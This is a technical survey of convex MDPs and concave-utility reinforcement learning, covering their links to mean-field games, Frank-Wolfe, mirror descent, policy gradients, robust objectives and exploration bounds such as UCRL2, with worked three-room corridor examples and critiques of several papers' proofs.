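In a mean-field game, a very large population of identical agents acts in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on how the population spreads over states and actions. A driver, for instance, wants to avoid crowded roads but is too small a part of the traffic to affect it. If the population has occupancy measure d, an agent that takes action a in state s receives R(s, a, d). An agent with its own occupancy measure d′ then has expected reward R(d) · d′. The exploitability of d is

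φ(d) = the largest value, over all d′ in K, of R(d) · (d′ − d).

This is the most one agent can gain by changing its policy while all the others keep theirs. It is zero in a Nash equilibrium.

*Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, Pérolat and colleagues, 2022) showed that a convex MDP with a differentiable f is a game of this kind, with the reward R(d) = −∇f(d). A minimiser d∗ of f is optimal for the reward −∇f(d∗), so no agent gains by deviating from it. The converse also holds because f is convex, so the minimisers of f are exactly the equilibria of the game.

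In the three-room corridor, suppose the goal is maximum entropy and 70% of the population turns left. Left then has a share of 0.332 and Right 0.142. The reward −log d − 1 is higher in Right by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so a single agent gains 0.332 · 0.85 ≈ 0.28 by always turning right. This gain is the exploitability. When half of the population turns left, both ends give the same reward and no agent gains by switching.

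The exploitability equals the quantity used in the Frank-Wolfe stopping rule, so it also bounds the error f(d) − f(d∗), which is 0.039 here. The crowd is only an interpretation of the equations. The crowd's occupancy measure is that of a single policy, so the equivalence holds for one agent.

In the theory of mean-field games, a standard condition that guarantees an equilibrium is monotonicity. It requires, for any two populations d and d′,

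(d − d′) · (R(d) − R(d′)) ≤ 0.

Roughly, rewards fall where the population grows. With R = −∇f, this inequality is a standard definition of convexity for differentiable functions, so the game is monotone exactly when f is convex. If the inequality is strict whenever d and d′ differ, meaning f is strictly convex, there is only one equilibrium. If agents in the corridor earned more in the more crowded end room, f would not be convex. "Everyone left", "everyone right" and the even split would then all be equilibria, although the even split would give the agents the least company.

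The equivalence holds only for mean-field games in which the reward is the gradient of some function and the transition probabilities do not depend on the population.

An equilibrium also differs from the best outcome for the population. In the two-action example with a target of 0.7, the rewards are 0.7 − p for action 1 and p − 0.7 for action 2. Both are zero at the equilibrium, p = 0.7. A planner who maximised the population's average reward would choose p = 0.6, where the average is 0.02, but every agent would then prefer action 1. Geist and colleagues mention the planner's problem, called mean-field control, as a possible special case of a convex MDP with a different objective.

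### Fictitious play and the zero-sum game

Fictitious play is a classic way to compute an equilibrium, in which every agent plays a best response to the average of all past populations. For the reward −∇f, this is Frank-Wolfe with equal weights. Hazan and colleagues' exploration algorithm is fictitious play with a fixed step size.

The connection gave Geist and colleagues what they believe is the first convergence rate for fictitious play in discrete rounds in a mean-field game. They first prove that if f(d) is within h of its minimum, the exploitability is at most h + √(2LDh), where L is the smoothness of f and D the squared diameter of K. With the standard Frank-Wolfe rate, the exploitability after N rounds is at most

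2LD/√(N + 1) + 2LD/(N + 1).

Earlier work proved a rate of 1/N for an idealised continuous-time version and conjectured 1/√N for discrete rounds. The bound confirms the conjecture for smooth f, so it covers entropy only if the entropy is smoothed. The standard analysis of Frank-Wolfe gives an exploitability of order 1/N for the best of the N rounds.

Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, connect the population to the reward player. The reward player's choices are gradients of f at points of K, so it can name a population d′ instead of a cost vector. The payment is then ∇f(d′) · d − f∗(∇f(d′)), which simplifies to

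f(d′) + ∇f(d′) · (d − d′).

This is the value at d of the tangent to f at d′. The tangent never lies above f and touches it at d′, so the reward player does best by choosing the actual population, d′ = d. In a mean-field game, the rewards are those for the actual population, as if the reward player always chose this best response. Under Follow the Leader, the reward player instead chooses the average of the past populations.

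Çelikok and colleagues mainly study the inverse problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. If an expert goes left seven times in ten, no fixed reward makes that policy the only optimal one, so they look for a population-dependent reward under which the expert has zero exploitability. A constant reward always meets this condition, so an informative answer requires further assumptions.

### Mirror descent on the policy

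Pérolat and colleagues developed a mirror-descent algorithm for mean-field games, and Geist and colleagues applied it to convex MDPs. It keeps a running total Q(s, a) for every state-action pair, which starts at zero, and a single policy π. In each round:

1. Compute the occupancy measure d of the current policy.
2. Set the reward to r = −∇f(d).
3. Compute the action values q(s, a), the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.
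4. Add α · q(s, a) to Q(s, a), where α is the step size.
5. Make π(a | s) proportional to e^Q(s, a), a formula known as the softmax.

Step 5 multiplies each action's old probability by e^(αq) and rescales, so this is multiplicative weights in every state.

For maximum entropy in the corridor, let θ = log(p/(1 − p)), the difference between the totals for left and right in Middle. Both end rooms lead back to Middle, so the two action values differ only by 0.9 times the difference between the end rooms' rewards. That reward difference is log((1 − p)/p) = −θ, so each round multiplies θ by 1 − 0.9α. With α = 0.5 and a start at p = 0.9, p falls to 0.77, 0.66, 0.59 and then 0.55 as the policy approaches the even split. If α is above about 2.2, θ changes sign every round and grows in size, so the policy moves away from the even split.

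The reward player can also use mirror descent, as in the general game, but the two algorithms are quite different.

| Method | Policy player | Reward player |
|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe | best response | gradient of f at the average of past visits |
| Mirror descent on the costs | best response | small step from the last cost vector |
| Mirror descent on the policy | small step from the last policy | gradient of f at the latest visits |

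In the last row, the order of play is reversed, so the reward player sees dₖ before choosing λₖ = ∇f(dₖ). The payment in round k is then exactly f(dₖ). The proof for the general game showed that the average payment is at most f(d∗) + R_π, where R_π is the policy player's average regret. The average of f(dₖ) over the rounds therefore satisfies the same bound, so at least one round's policy satisfies it too, and a mixture is no longer necessary.

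But the policy player now has to choose its policy before it sees the reward, so a best response to the last reward can have high regret. In the corridor, it made the player switch endlessly. Updating the policy in small steps keeps the regret low.

Mirror descent also needs less computation per round than fictitious play. Step 3 only evaluates the current policy, whereas fictitious play computes a best response, which requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem. Geist and colleagues add that a running total of action values may be easier to approximate than an average of occupancy measures. But the algorithm still needs the current policy's visit frequencies to compute the reward, so a large environment would require a good density estimator.

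They also contrast the method with that of Zahavy and colleagues, which they say relies on the conjugate of f and on rewards that depend on all past visits. However, Follow the Leader needs only the gradient, not the conjugate.

### A comparison in four rooms

Geist and colleagues compared mirror descent with fictitious play in a grid world of four connected rooms, where the agent starts in the upper-left corner. Moves are deterministic, and both algorithms knew the transitions and computed everything exactly. There were four tasks:

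- The first was to maximise the entropy of the state visits.
- The second was to match a target distribution concentrated on separate squares. No agent can match it exactly, because it has to cross the cells between them.
- The third was to collect reward with a quadratic penalty for entering costly areas.
- In the last, the agent had to bring its expected value under three different rewards as close to 1 as possible.

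Fictitious play ran for 300 rounds, and mirror descent ran until it had used about as many policy evaluations as fictitious play. Matching the number of evaluations makes the comparison fair, because each best response in fictitious play takes several evaluations.

Mirror descent improved the objective and reduced the exploitability faster in all four tasks. In the entropy task, the final entropies were almost the same, but mirror descent had a much lower exploitability and visibly more even visits. Similarly, in the corridor at p = 0.55, the entropy is only 0.002 below its maximum, but the exploitability is 0.052. This is because f is flat near the optimum, while the reward difference between the two ends shrinks only in proportion to the distance from the optimum. Exploitability is also useful in the matching task, where nobody knows in advance how small the divergence can get.

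The penalty task has several equilibria. Fictitious play favoured one route because its best responses are deterministic, while mirror descent spread its visits over several routes.

Geist and colleagues tried fictitious play with two other step-size rules, which did no better. They did not test the Frank-Wolfe variants with away steps or full correction, which avoid much of the zigzagging of the plain method. Their results come from one small, fully known environment, so they do not show how the methods compare when the agent has to estimate its visit frequencies.

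### A proof for finite steps

Pérolat and colleagues proved convergence only in continuous time, where the update steps are infinitely small. *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent* (Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence for finite update steps, using a slightly different algorithm called MD-CURL. The algorithm works with episodes of H time steps, and both the policy and the objective may depend on the time step.

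In round k, MD-CURL chooses the policy π that minimises

∇f(dₖ) · d_π + (1/τ) · Γ(π, πₖ),

where τ is the step size. Γ is the expected sum of log(π(a | s)/πₖ(a | s)) over an episode in which the agent follows π. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so Γ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole paths. Moreno and colleagues prove that it is also a Bregman divergence between occupancy measures, so the standard theory of mirror descent applies.

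With many other divergences, the algorithm would have to project its result back onto K in every round. Here the penalty splits into one term per step, and the solution has a closed form. The new policy is proportional to πₖ(a | s) · e^(τQ̃(s, a)), and the agent computes Q̃ backwards from the last step of the episode:

Q̃ₕ(s, a) = −∇fₕ(s, a) + the expected value, over the next state s′, of (1/τ) · log Σ πₖ(a′ | s′) · e^(τQ̃ₕ₊₁(s′, a′)).

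The sum runs over the next action a′. Pérolat and colleagues' action values are for an agent that keeps its old policy for the rest of the episode. Q̃ also accounts for the policy changes at later steps.

After N rounds, the best policy so far has a value of f within

ℓH · √(2Γ₀/N)

of the minimum. Here ℓ limits how fast the objective for one step can change, and Γ₀ is the divergence from the initial policy to an optimal one. If the initial policy chooses uniformly among A actions, Γ₀ is at most H log A. With 20 steps, four actions and ℓ = 1, the bound falls below 1 after about 22,000 rounds. The theorem covers the best of all rounds, whereas the algorithm as printed returns the last policy. In a known environment this is easy to fix, because the agent can compute f for every policy and keep the best one.

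In experiments, Moreno and colleagues found that MD-CURL performed as well as Pérolat and colleagues' algorithm. They report that a 2022 survey had found Pérolat and colleagues' algorithm to be faster than both Frank-Wolfe and policy gradient, so having the proof does not appear to mean giving up speed.

They also consider goals that change from day to day. A power company may want to charge electric cars so that total consumption follows its production, which is different every day. Its planners know how a battery charges but not when people will plug in their cars. In the second algorithm, Greedy MD-CURL, the learner does the following in each episode:

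1. It sends the current policy to one or more agents and observes the random disturbances they meet.
2. It updates its estimate of how often each disturbance occurs.
3. It learns the episode's objective and makes one MD-CURL update in the estimated model.

The regret is the total of the objectives over T episodes, minus the total for the best single policy in hindsight. Each episode counts separately, so a bad episode adds to the regret even if the visits averaged over all episodes are good. Moreno and colleagues prove that the regret grows more slowly than T, and in some cases only logarithmically, depending on what the learner knows about the dynamics. When only the disturbances are unknown, the bound does not have the factor of √S found in bounds for methods based on optimistic exploration. If the learner does not know the dynamics at all, the regret still grows more slowly than T, but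 other algorithms have better bounds.

### The gradient of a convex goal

A neural network cannot store a separate total for every state and action. Its policy π_θ depends on parameters θ, and policy gradient methods move θ in the direction that improves the objective. By the chain rule,

∇_θ f(d_θ) = Σ (∂f/∂d(s, a)) · ∇_θ d_θ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. For a fixed reward r, the ordinary objective r · d_θ has the gradient Σ r(s, a) · ∇_θ d_θ(s, a). If r is −∇f at the current visits, the two gradients differ only in sign. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result for ordinary rewards, then gives

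∇_θ f(d_θ) = −Σ d_θ(s) · q(s, a) · ∇_θ π_θ(a | s),

where q(s, a) is the action value under this reward. An agent can therefore minimise f with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm if it recomputes the reward after every update.

The reward must stay fixed while the agent computes the gradient, even though it depends on θ. If the agent also differentiated through the reward, it would maximise the average reward collected. In the two-action example, that average is the planner's objective, so the agent would end at p = 0.6 instead of 0.7.

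With p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) in that example, the gradient with respect to θ is 2(p − 0.7) · p(1 − p). Mirror descent changes θ by 2α(0.7 − p), without the factor p(1 − p). A policy-gradient step is therefore tiny when the policy is almost deterministic. At p = 0.001, it is about a thousand times smaller than the mirror descent step with the same α.

### A saddle problem for every step

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, took a less direct route. They argued that the terms in the chain rule are hard to estimate, since ∇f depends on the occupancy measure and estimates of distributions over large spaces converge slowly. Their method uses the Fenchel conjugate to avoid estimating the occupancy measure explicitly. With the signs changed to fit a minimisation, it solves

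min over x, max over λ, of λ · d_θ + δ · x · ∇_θ(λ · d_θ) − f∗(λ) + ½δ‖x‖²

for a small number δ. Here x is a direction in which to move the parameters, and ∇_θ(λ · d_θ) is an ordinary policy gradient for the fixed cost λ.

As δ goes to zero, the best x becomes −∇_θ f(d_θ), the direction of steepest descent. The first two terms approximate the expected cost after a move of δx. Maximising over λ turns this cost into the value of f at the new visits, which is about f(d_θ) + δ · x · ∇_θ f(d_θ). Adding ½δ‖x‖² and minimising over x then gives x = −∇_θ f(d_θ). In the two-action example at p = 0.5, the solution is x = 0.1/(1 + 0.125δ), which tends to 0.1, the negative of the gradient at that point.

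Geist and colleagues point out that this method reduces a convex MDP to a sequence of zero-sum games. It requires a new game for every gradient step, whereas Zahavy and colleagues play a single game for the whole problem.

The agent still needs density estimation in the extra game if λ has a separate entry for every state-action pair. When the agent estimates all expected costs from sampled episodes, the best λ as δ goes to zero is the gradient of f at the observed visit shares. The solution x is then the same as the one the direct formula gives for those shares. The extra game can help only if λ has a simpler form, such as a neural network that generalises across states.

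Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared error of their estimate shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of episodes, apart from a small error from cutting episodes short. The bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is 10¹² for γ = 0.99, so it helps little in choosing the number of episodes for long tasks.

### The direct formula and its sampling problems

Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the direct formula in *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* and argued that it is as easy to use as the ordinary one. The agent runs a few episodes, estimates its visit frequencies, computes the reward from them, and then uses the same episodes to estimate the action values. The formula also holds if f is not convex, though the agent may then end in a local optimum.

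Using the same episodes to compute the reward and update the policy creates a bias. Suppose each episode in the two-action example consists of one action, and the agent computes the reward from the observed share of action 1 in n episodes. Each action in those episodes raises its own observed share and so changes the reward used to reinforce it. With n = 10, the average update is zero at p ≈ 0.722 instead of 0.7. With n = 1, the updates always push towards p = 1. In both cases, the resulting policy also minimises the average of f over n pooled episodes, which is the finite-trial objective of Mutti and colleagues. Estimating the reward from separate episodes removes the bias in this example because the gradient of f is linear.

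The sample-based algorithm that Kumar and colleagues propose has a more serious problem. It updates a state's estimated visits from the visits to the next state, but the conservation law for occupancy measures uses the visits to the preceding states. In the corridor, the printed update converges to equal estimates for Left and Right under any policy that visits both, so the estimates would not show that the agent visits one of them too often. The algorithm also computes action values as if the agent chose the lowest-cost action at every later step, while the formula requires the values of the current policy. Counting visits and evaluating the current policy would fix both problems. The paper has no experiments that could have revealed them.

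### Local optima

Since f(d_θ) is usually not convex in the policy's parameters, gradient descent might stop at a poor local optimum. Zhang and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, hidden convexity rules this out when the parameters are a table of action probabilities. Let d be the current occupancy measure and d∗ a better one. By convexity, f at (1 − ε)d + εd∗ is at most (1 − ε)f(d) + εf(d∗), which is below f(d). The division rule turns this point of K into a policy. If the current policy visits every state, a small ε changes the action probabilities only a little. There is therefore a better policy nearby, so the current one cannot be a local optimum.

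With exact gradients, Zhang and colleagues obtain an error of order 1/N after N steps. If f is strongly convex, the error shrinks exponentially. The best rate previously known for this form of policy gradient with ordinary rewards was 1/√N.

The argument can fail if the agent never visits some states. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or enter a second room, where one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Its policy is to take the sure reward and, if it were in the room, to press the wrong button. Occasionally entering the room would lower its expected reward, and switching buttons makes no difference because it never enters. The policy is a local optimum, although the best policy gets twice the reward. The coverage assumption in many convergence proofs rules this out.

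With function approximation, the policies available may not include the one that the argument requires. Take an agent that moves up or down twice, as in Hazan and colleagues' six-state example, but whose network gives the same probability p of moving up in every state. Ending at the top pays 1, ending at the bottom pays 0.8, and the middle pays nothing. The expected reward is

p² + 0.8(1 − p)²,

which has a minimum at p = 4/9. From any start below that, gradient ascent leads to p = 0 and a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. With a separate probability for each state, an agent that sometimes reaches the upper state could first learn to move up there, and then find that moving up at the start pays more. The objective here is an ordinary linear reward, so the problem comes entirely from the restricted policy. Larger networks restrict the policy less, but the proofs for tables do not carry over to them.

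### An adversary that changes the goal

All of these methods assume that f is the right objective. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who knows it only approximately. They give f a parameter ξ and solve

min over θ, max over ξ in Ξ, of f_ξ(d_θ),

where Ξ is a set of plausible parameters. Their adversary chooses ξ, and so the goal itself. The reward player in the Fenchel game only chooses among linear pieces of a goal that stays the same. Robustness to uncertain rewards is the special case in which ξ is a reward and f_ξ(d) = −ξ · d. Constrained MDPs fit as well, with the prices of the constraints as ξ.

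The robust problem that Liu and colleagues study is itself a convex MDP, although they describe their framework as a strict generalisation of reinforcement learning with general utilities. They assume that every f_ξ is convex in d, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst case over Ξ is a single convex function of d. This function may have kinks and be hard to evaluate.

They propose one algorithm for objectives that are strongly concave in ξ and another for objectives that are not concave in ξ. The first takes several gradient steps to improve ξ before each step on θ. The second adds penalties that keep both players near a recent anchor point. It also uses extragradient steps, which compute gradients at a trial point ahead of the current one. This lookahead counters cycling, much as the optimistic gradients in ReLOAD do.

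| Objective as a function of ξ | Squared size of the gradient after N rounds | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | order 1/√N | accurate gradients and a nearly exact best ξ |
| Not concave | order (log N)/N | Minty condition |

The gradient in the first row is that of the worst-case objective, and the rate uses a step size that shrinks with N. With a constant step size, the same theorem gives 1/N. The Minty condition in the second row requires a fixed pair (θ∗, ξ∗) such that the players' joint gradient step never points away from it. Both results guarantee only a stationary point, where a gradient step moves neither player. Liu and colleagues prove global convergence only for a known environment with a table of states and actions, where the algorithm can optimise d directly.

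A stationary point may not be robust. Suppose the target ξ in the two-action example is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and the loss is f_ξ = (p − ξ)². The robust choice is p = 0.7, with a worst-case loss of 0.01. But p = ξ = 0.6 is a stationary point, since both gradients are zero there, and its worst-case loss is 0.04. At this point, the adversary has stopped at the target that minimizes the agent's loss. The objective is not concave in ξ and violates the Minty condition, so the theorem does not cover even this simple kind of uncertainty.

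Their example without concavity is exploration in a feature space, with features such as speed and distance in traffic. The agent tries to maximise the smallest eigenvalue of Σ d(s, a)φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ, where φ(s, a) is the feature vector. This eigenvalue measures how well the agent covers the direction in feature space that it explores least. The adversary changes how the features are computed from the underlying data, for instance when a designer has used average speed instead of commuting time.

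Each experiment tests one algorithm. In the first, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, to be helpful while respecting a safety limit. The objective fell during training and then levelled off. The convergence theorem as stated does not apply here, because the objective is linear, not strongly concave, in the penalty weight on the safety limit. The second experiment used a small synthetic exploration problem, where the objective and both players' gradients also fell and levelled off. The paper reports only such convergence curves. It does not compare the robust policies with ordinary ones after a change in the objective, so it has not tested whether the training makes policies more robust in practice.

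## Learning the environment while the reward changes

Many of the guarantees so far assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities or has an oracle that replaces that knowledge. An agent that learns the transitions from its own experience needs enough data for both the policy player and the reward player.

### Two sources of error

Suppose the door to Left in the three-room corridor sometimes jams, and the agent doesn't know how often. It can't be sure which policy is best for the current reward, so the policy player may not play a best response. It also doesn't know how much time it will spend in Left if it tries the door with probability p, so the reward player may compute the gradient of f at the wrong point. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the policy player's problem, because an agent can find a good policy for a fixed reward without working out its visit shares.

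Zahavy and colleagues analyse two designs for the policy player. One solves each round's reinforcement-learning problem almost completely, and the other makes a single update per round. For both, they assume that the reward player knows the true occupancy measures.

### Solving each round's problem

Finding a policy within ε of the best for a fixed reward takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. In the game, the policies found in early rounds can be less accurate, as long as the policy player's average regret shrinks at least as fast as the reward player's. An accuracy of 1/√k in round k matches an average regret of order 1/√N after N rounds, and an accuracy of 1/k matches one of order 1/N.

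| Reward player's average regret | Accuracy in round k | Samples in round k | Rounds needed | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order 1/√N | 1/√k | k | 1/ε² | 1/(2ε⁴) |
| order 1/N | 1/k | k² | 1/ε | 1/(3ε³) |

The totals are the sums of k (upper row) and k² (lower row) over all rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ε = 0.01, the upper row gives 10,000 rounds and 50 million samples, and the lower row gives 100 rounds and about 340,000 samples. A reward player with low regret therefore needs far fewer samples.

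Other accuracy schedules do no better. With an accuracy of 1/kᵖ and a reward player whose regret is no larger, the game takes ε^(−1/p) rounds and ε^(−(2+1/p)) samples. The number of samples falls as p grows, but once the policy player is more accurate than the reward player, further accuracy uses more samples without reducing the total error. The best values are therefore p = ½ and p = 1, as in the table. The paper's appendix gives the number of rounds as 1/εᵖ and says that the total increases with p, but its final results are correct. Solving every round's problem to the final accuracy ε gives the same orders, but requires fixing ε in advance.

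The full bounds also contain the factor t²SA, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and t is the mixing time. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps until the agent's state no longer depends on where it started.

### One optimistic update per round

The second design uses UCRL2, an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. UCRL2 counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It then builds a confidence set of all transition tables that are plausible given these counts. For a state-action pair tried n times, the absolute differences between a table's probabilities and the observed frequencies may sum to at most order √(S/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where S is the number of states.

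The agent then plans optimistically, choosing the policy and the plausible transition table that together give the highest reward. If an action has led to a good room in 30% of tries and the permitted difference is 0.2, the agent plans with a 40% chance, because moving 0.1 of the probability from one room to another changes two entries by 0.1 each. When the permitted difference shrinks to 0.02, it plans with 31%. Optimism makes the agent try actions it knows little about, and each try shrinks the confidence set.

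In the original problem, the reward is unknown but fixed. In the game, it is known but changes. The main argument for low regret still works, most simply when each round is an episode with a fresh start:

1. With high probability, the true transition table is in the confidence set. This depends only on the transitions, so the data collected under old rewards stay valid.
2. The planner's predicted reward is therefore at least the best achievable reward for the current round.
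3. The regret in that round is at most the predicted reward minus the policy's true expected reward. These two numbers belong to the same policy and the same reward, so they differ only because the transition tables differ.
4. At a pair with n earlier tries, the wrong table costs at most order √(S/n) times the range of possible future rewards. Over N steps, the sum of 1/√n is at most 2√(SAN), so the average cost per step is of order S√(A/N) times that range.

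The reward player chooses rewards after seeing the data used to estimate the environment, which could invalidate a confidence interval for a single expected value. UCRL2's confidence set bounds the error in the whole distribution over next states, so it remains valid whichever rewards the player chooses.

Zahavy and colleagues state this result in Lemma 3 for a single run without restarts. The average regret is at most of order

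D · S · √(A log(N/δ)/N),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. D is the diameter of the environment, the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, if the agent takes the quickest route. (It is unrelated to the D in the Frank-Wolfe bounds.) To push this below ε, N has to be of order D²S²A/ε². Each round takes one step, so this is also the number of samples.

UCRL2's sample bound grows as 1/ε², which is better than 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ when ε is small, but it has an extra factor of S. If D and the mixing time are about equal, and we ignore constants, logarithms and δ, UCRL2 needs fewer samples than the 1/ε⁴ design only when ε is below 1/√S, and fewer than the 1/ε³ design only when ε is below 1/S. For 100 states, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.01.

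*Accommodating Picky Customers* (2020) supports the argument for episodes. In its setting, each episode has its own known weights for several objectives. Whatever weights came before, the agent's shortfall under the current episode's weights is bounded by terms that shrink as its visit counts grow. The leading term contains √(min(q, S)/n), where q is the number of objectives. In a convex MDP with a separate cost for every state-action pair, q is at least S, so this becomes √(S/n), as in UCRL2.

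The policy player can also use mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO), which adds optimistic exploration to mirror descent on the policy. MDPO is closer to the algorithms people use with neural networks. For episodes of H steps with known, changing rewards, Zahavy and colleagues cite an average regret of order H²S√(A/N) for MDPO and HS√(A log N/N) for UCRL2. MDPO's bound is larger by a factor of H, so MDPO needs about H² times as many episodes for the same guarantee, or 400 times as many for H = 20.

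### The failure probability

Lemma 4 of the same paper converts the regret bound into a bound on the number of samples, but adds a factor of 1/δ², where δ is the probability of failure. When δ is 1%, this factor is 10,000. The bounds for solving each round's problem contain 1/δ³ and 1/δ⁴, which are 1 million and 100 million for the same δ. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the dependence on δ should be only logarithmic and conjecture that a better proof exists.

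The large factors come from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative error exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε. Making this bound equal δ requires a mean error of εδ. But the regret bound in Lemma 3 already holds with probability 1 − δ, and the game's error is at most the sum of the two regrets. If Lemma 3 is correct, the error is therefore below ε with probability 1 − δ after order D²S²A log(N/δ)/ε² steps. This argument doesn't need Markov's inequality, so δ appears only inside the logarithm.

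### What the reward player has to know

The assumption that the reward player knows the true visits is more serious. If the agent estimates them from scratch in every round, as in Hazan and colleagues' exploration algorithm, the total goes back up to 1/ε³ even for a smooth goal. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the agent instead learn the transition table from all past episodes and use it to calculate the current policy's visits. They conjecture that this reduces the total to 1/ε², the same rate as for ordinary reinforcement learning.

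Tiapkin and colleagues' forecaster needs only one episode per round. That is also enough to get this rate for smooth goals if the reward player follows the leader using the observed visits. The reward player fixes λₖ before the episode starts, so the error λₖ · (d̂ₖ − dₖ) is zero in expectation, and its average over N rounds is of order 1/√N. The average of the observed visits also comes within about √(SA/N) of the average of the expected visits, in summed absolute difference. If the gradient of f is bounded, both errors shrink as fast as the policy player's average regret, so the total number of episodes stays at order 1/ε².

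### A single run without restarts

The proof sketch for Lemma 3 has a gap that matters if the agent can't restart. In the sketch, UCRL2 computes a new policy at every step, and the reward the agent collects is supposed to stay close to the best average reward for each λₖ. This can't hold for every sequence of rewards. Suppose there are two rooms, the agent can move to either one at each step, and a coin toss decides which room gives a reward of 1 at that step and which gives 0. If the reward from any one toss stayed fixed, the best policy would go to the room with reward 1 and stay there, averaging 1 per step in the long run. But the agent has to choose its room before each toss, so it collects only ½ per step on average.

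The original UCRL2 keeps each policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Each change of policy can lose up to D in reward, because the agent may be in the wrong place for the new policy, but there are few changes. If the policy changes at every step, these losses no longer become negligible. The example shows that the sketch doesn't prove Lemma 3, but it doesn't refute the lemma, which concerns the policies' long-run values rather than the reward collected.

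*Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) had already studied this difficulty. Its agent acts in one continuous run and receives a vector of outcomes at each step, such as a score for each of several objectives. The goal is to maximise a concave function g of the average outcome vector. If the outcomes simply record which state-action pair the agent visits, this is a convex MDP with f = −g, except that g applies to the actual visits in one run rather than expected visits. Regret is measured against a benchmark, the best value of g over the polytope of long-run visit shares, and equals the benchmark minus the value the agent achieves. Cheung proves that no policy can beat this benchmark on average by more than a term of order D/T after T steps.

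He assumes only that the agent can get from any state to any other. In his example, each of several outer states has an action that keeps the agent there and scores a point for that state. The agent should score equally often in all of them, but travelling between them scores nothing.

Suppose two rooms are four steps apart, and the regret is half the summed absolute difference between each room's share of the agent's time and ½. An agent that knew the run would end at step 10,000 could spend half of its time in each room and walk between them only once. Cheung's agent doesn't know when the run will end, so it has to keep its regret low throughout. The table compares different lengths of stay.

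| Steps per stay | Time spent walking | Largest regret between steps 5,000 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | almost none | 0.50 |

Short stays waste the agent's time on walking between rooms, while very long stays mean it has hardly seen the other room by step 5,000. For stays of ℓ steps, walking takes up about 4/ℓ of the time, and the imbalance between the rooms at step t is up to about ℓ/t. The two quantities are equal at ℓ = 2√t, so the stays should get longer as the run goes on.

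Cheung proves a general version of this trade-off. If the agent switches at least T^α times in T steps, for some α between 0 and 1, its regret is at least of order 1/T^(1−α). If it switches less often, its regret is either at least of that order or, at some point in the second half of the run, at least of order D/T^α. The exponents match at α = ½, so no policy can keep its regret below order 1/√T at all times, even if it knows the environment perfectly.

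A stationary policy can't solve this problem either. If the agent leaves a room with a fixed probability, it spends the same share of its time walking no matter how long the run lasts, and if it never leaves, it sees only one room. The problem doesn't arise in unichain environments, or in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a single stationary policy is enough.

A reward player that updates at every step makes the agent switch far too often. Suppose the goal is to minimize the squared distance from an even split of visits between two rooms. The gradient then gives a higher reward to the room with fewer visits. The agent walks there, and after one step in the room the visit counts are equal. After two, that room has more visits, so the other room has the higher reward and the agent turns back. It spends two thirds of its time travelling between the rooms.

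Cheung's algorithm, Toc-UCRL2, therefore delays changes to the reward. It keeps the same policy for a while, and a threshold on the gradient controls how long it waits before responding to a new gradient. In the conference version, Cheung (2019) describes the method as a combination of Frank-Wolfe, UCRL2 and this threshold. Because the average outcomes are also unknown, the algorithm needs a second confidence set for them and plans with the most favourable plausible values. In its one run, the agent follows a policy that changes over time, so it doesn't have to draw a policy from a list at the start.

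### When there are too many states to count

UCRL2 needs a count for every transition, which is impossible in a very large environment. Lin and colleagues replace the table with a model based on features. Each state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s, a), each state has a known feature vector ψ(s′), and the transition probabilities are

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′).

The agent has to learn only the matrix M. With ten features for state-action pairs and ten for states, M has 100 entries, regardless of the number of states. A full transition table is the special case in which every state-action pair and every state has its own feature.

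This model, called a bilinear MDP, also makes visits easy to calculate. Let ω be the expected value of φ at the previous step of an episode. Substituting the model into the conservation law gives ωᵀMψ(s) as the chance of being in state s. Multiplying this by π(a | s) gives the share of the pair (s, a), so the reward player can calculate the share of any pair from ω and M without calculating the others.

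Their algorithm, OCUPO, is a form of mirror descent on the policy. In each round:

1. The agent runs its current policy and estimates M by regression.
2. It estimates ω for each step and sets the reward to −∇f at the estimated visits.
3. It estimates the current policy's action values, with a bonus for actions whose features are rare in its data.
4. It makes a mirror descent step with these values.

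The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The simplest version collects new episodes in every round and averages their features to estimate ω. It takes about 1/ε² rounds with about 1/ε² episodes each, or about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total.

A second version runs one episode per round and keeps all old episodes, as Zahavy and colleagues suggested. Old episodes come from other policies, so their average features are wrong for the current policy. But the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the agent can still learn from individual transitions. Suppose one feature is a robot's battery level, and the agent wants its expected value at step 5. Given the state at step 5, the current policy determines the expected feature directly. A regression on the stored transitions then predicts it from the state and action at step 4, another predicts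 it from those at step 3, and so on back to the start. Lin and colleagues call this backward feature regression. It reduces the total number of episodes to order 1/ε².

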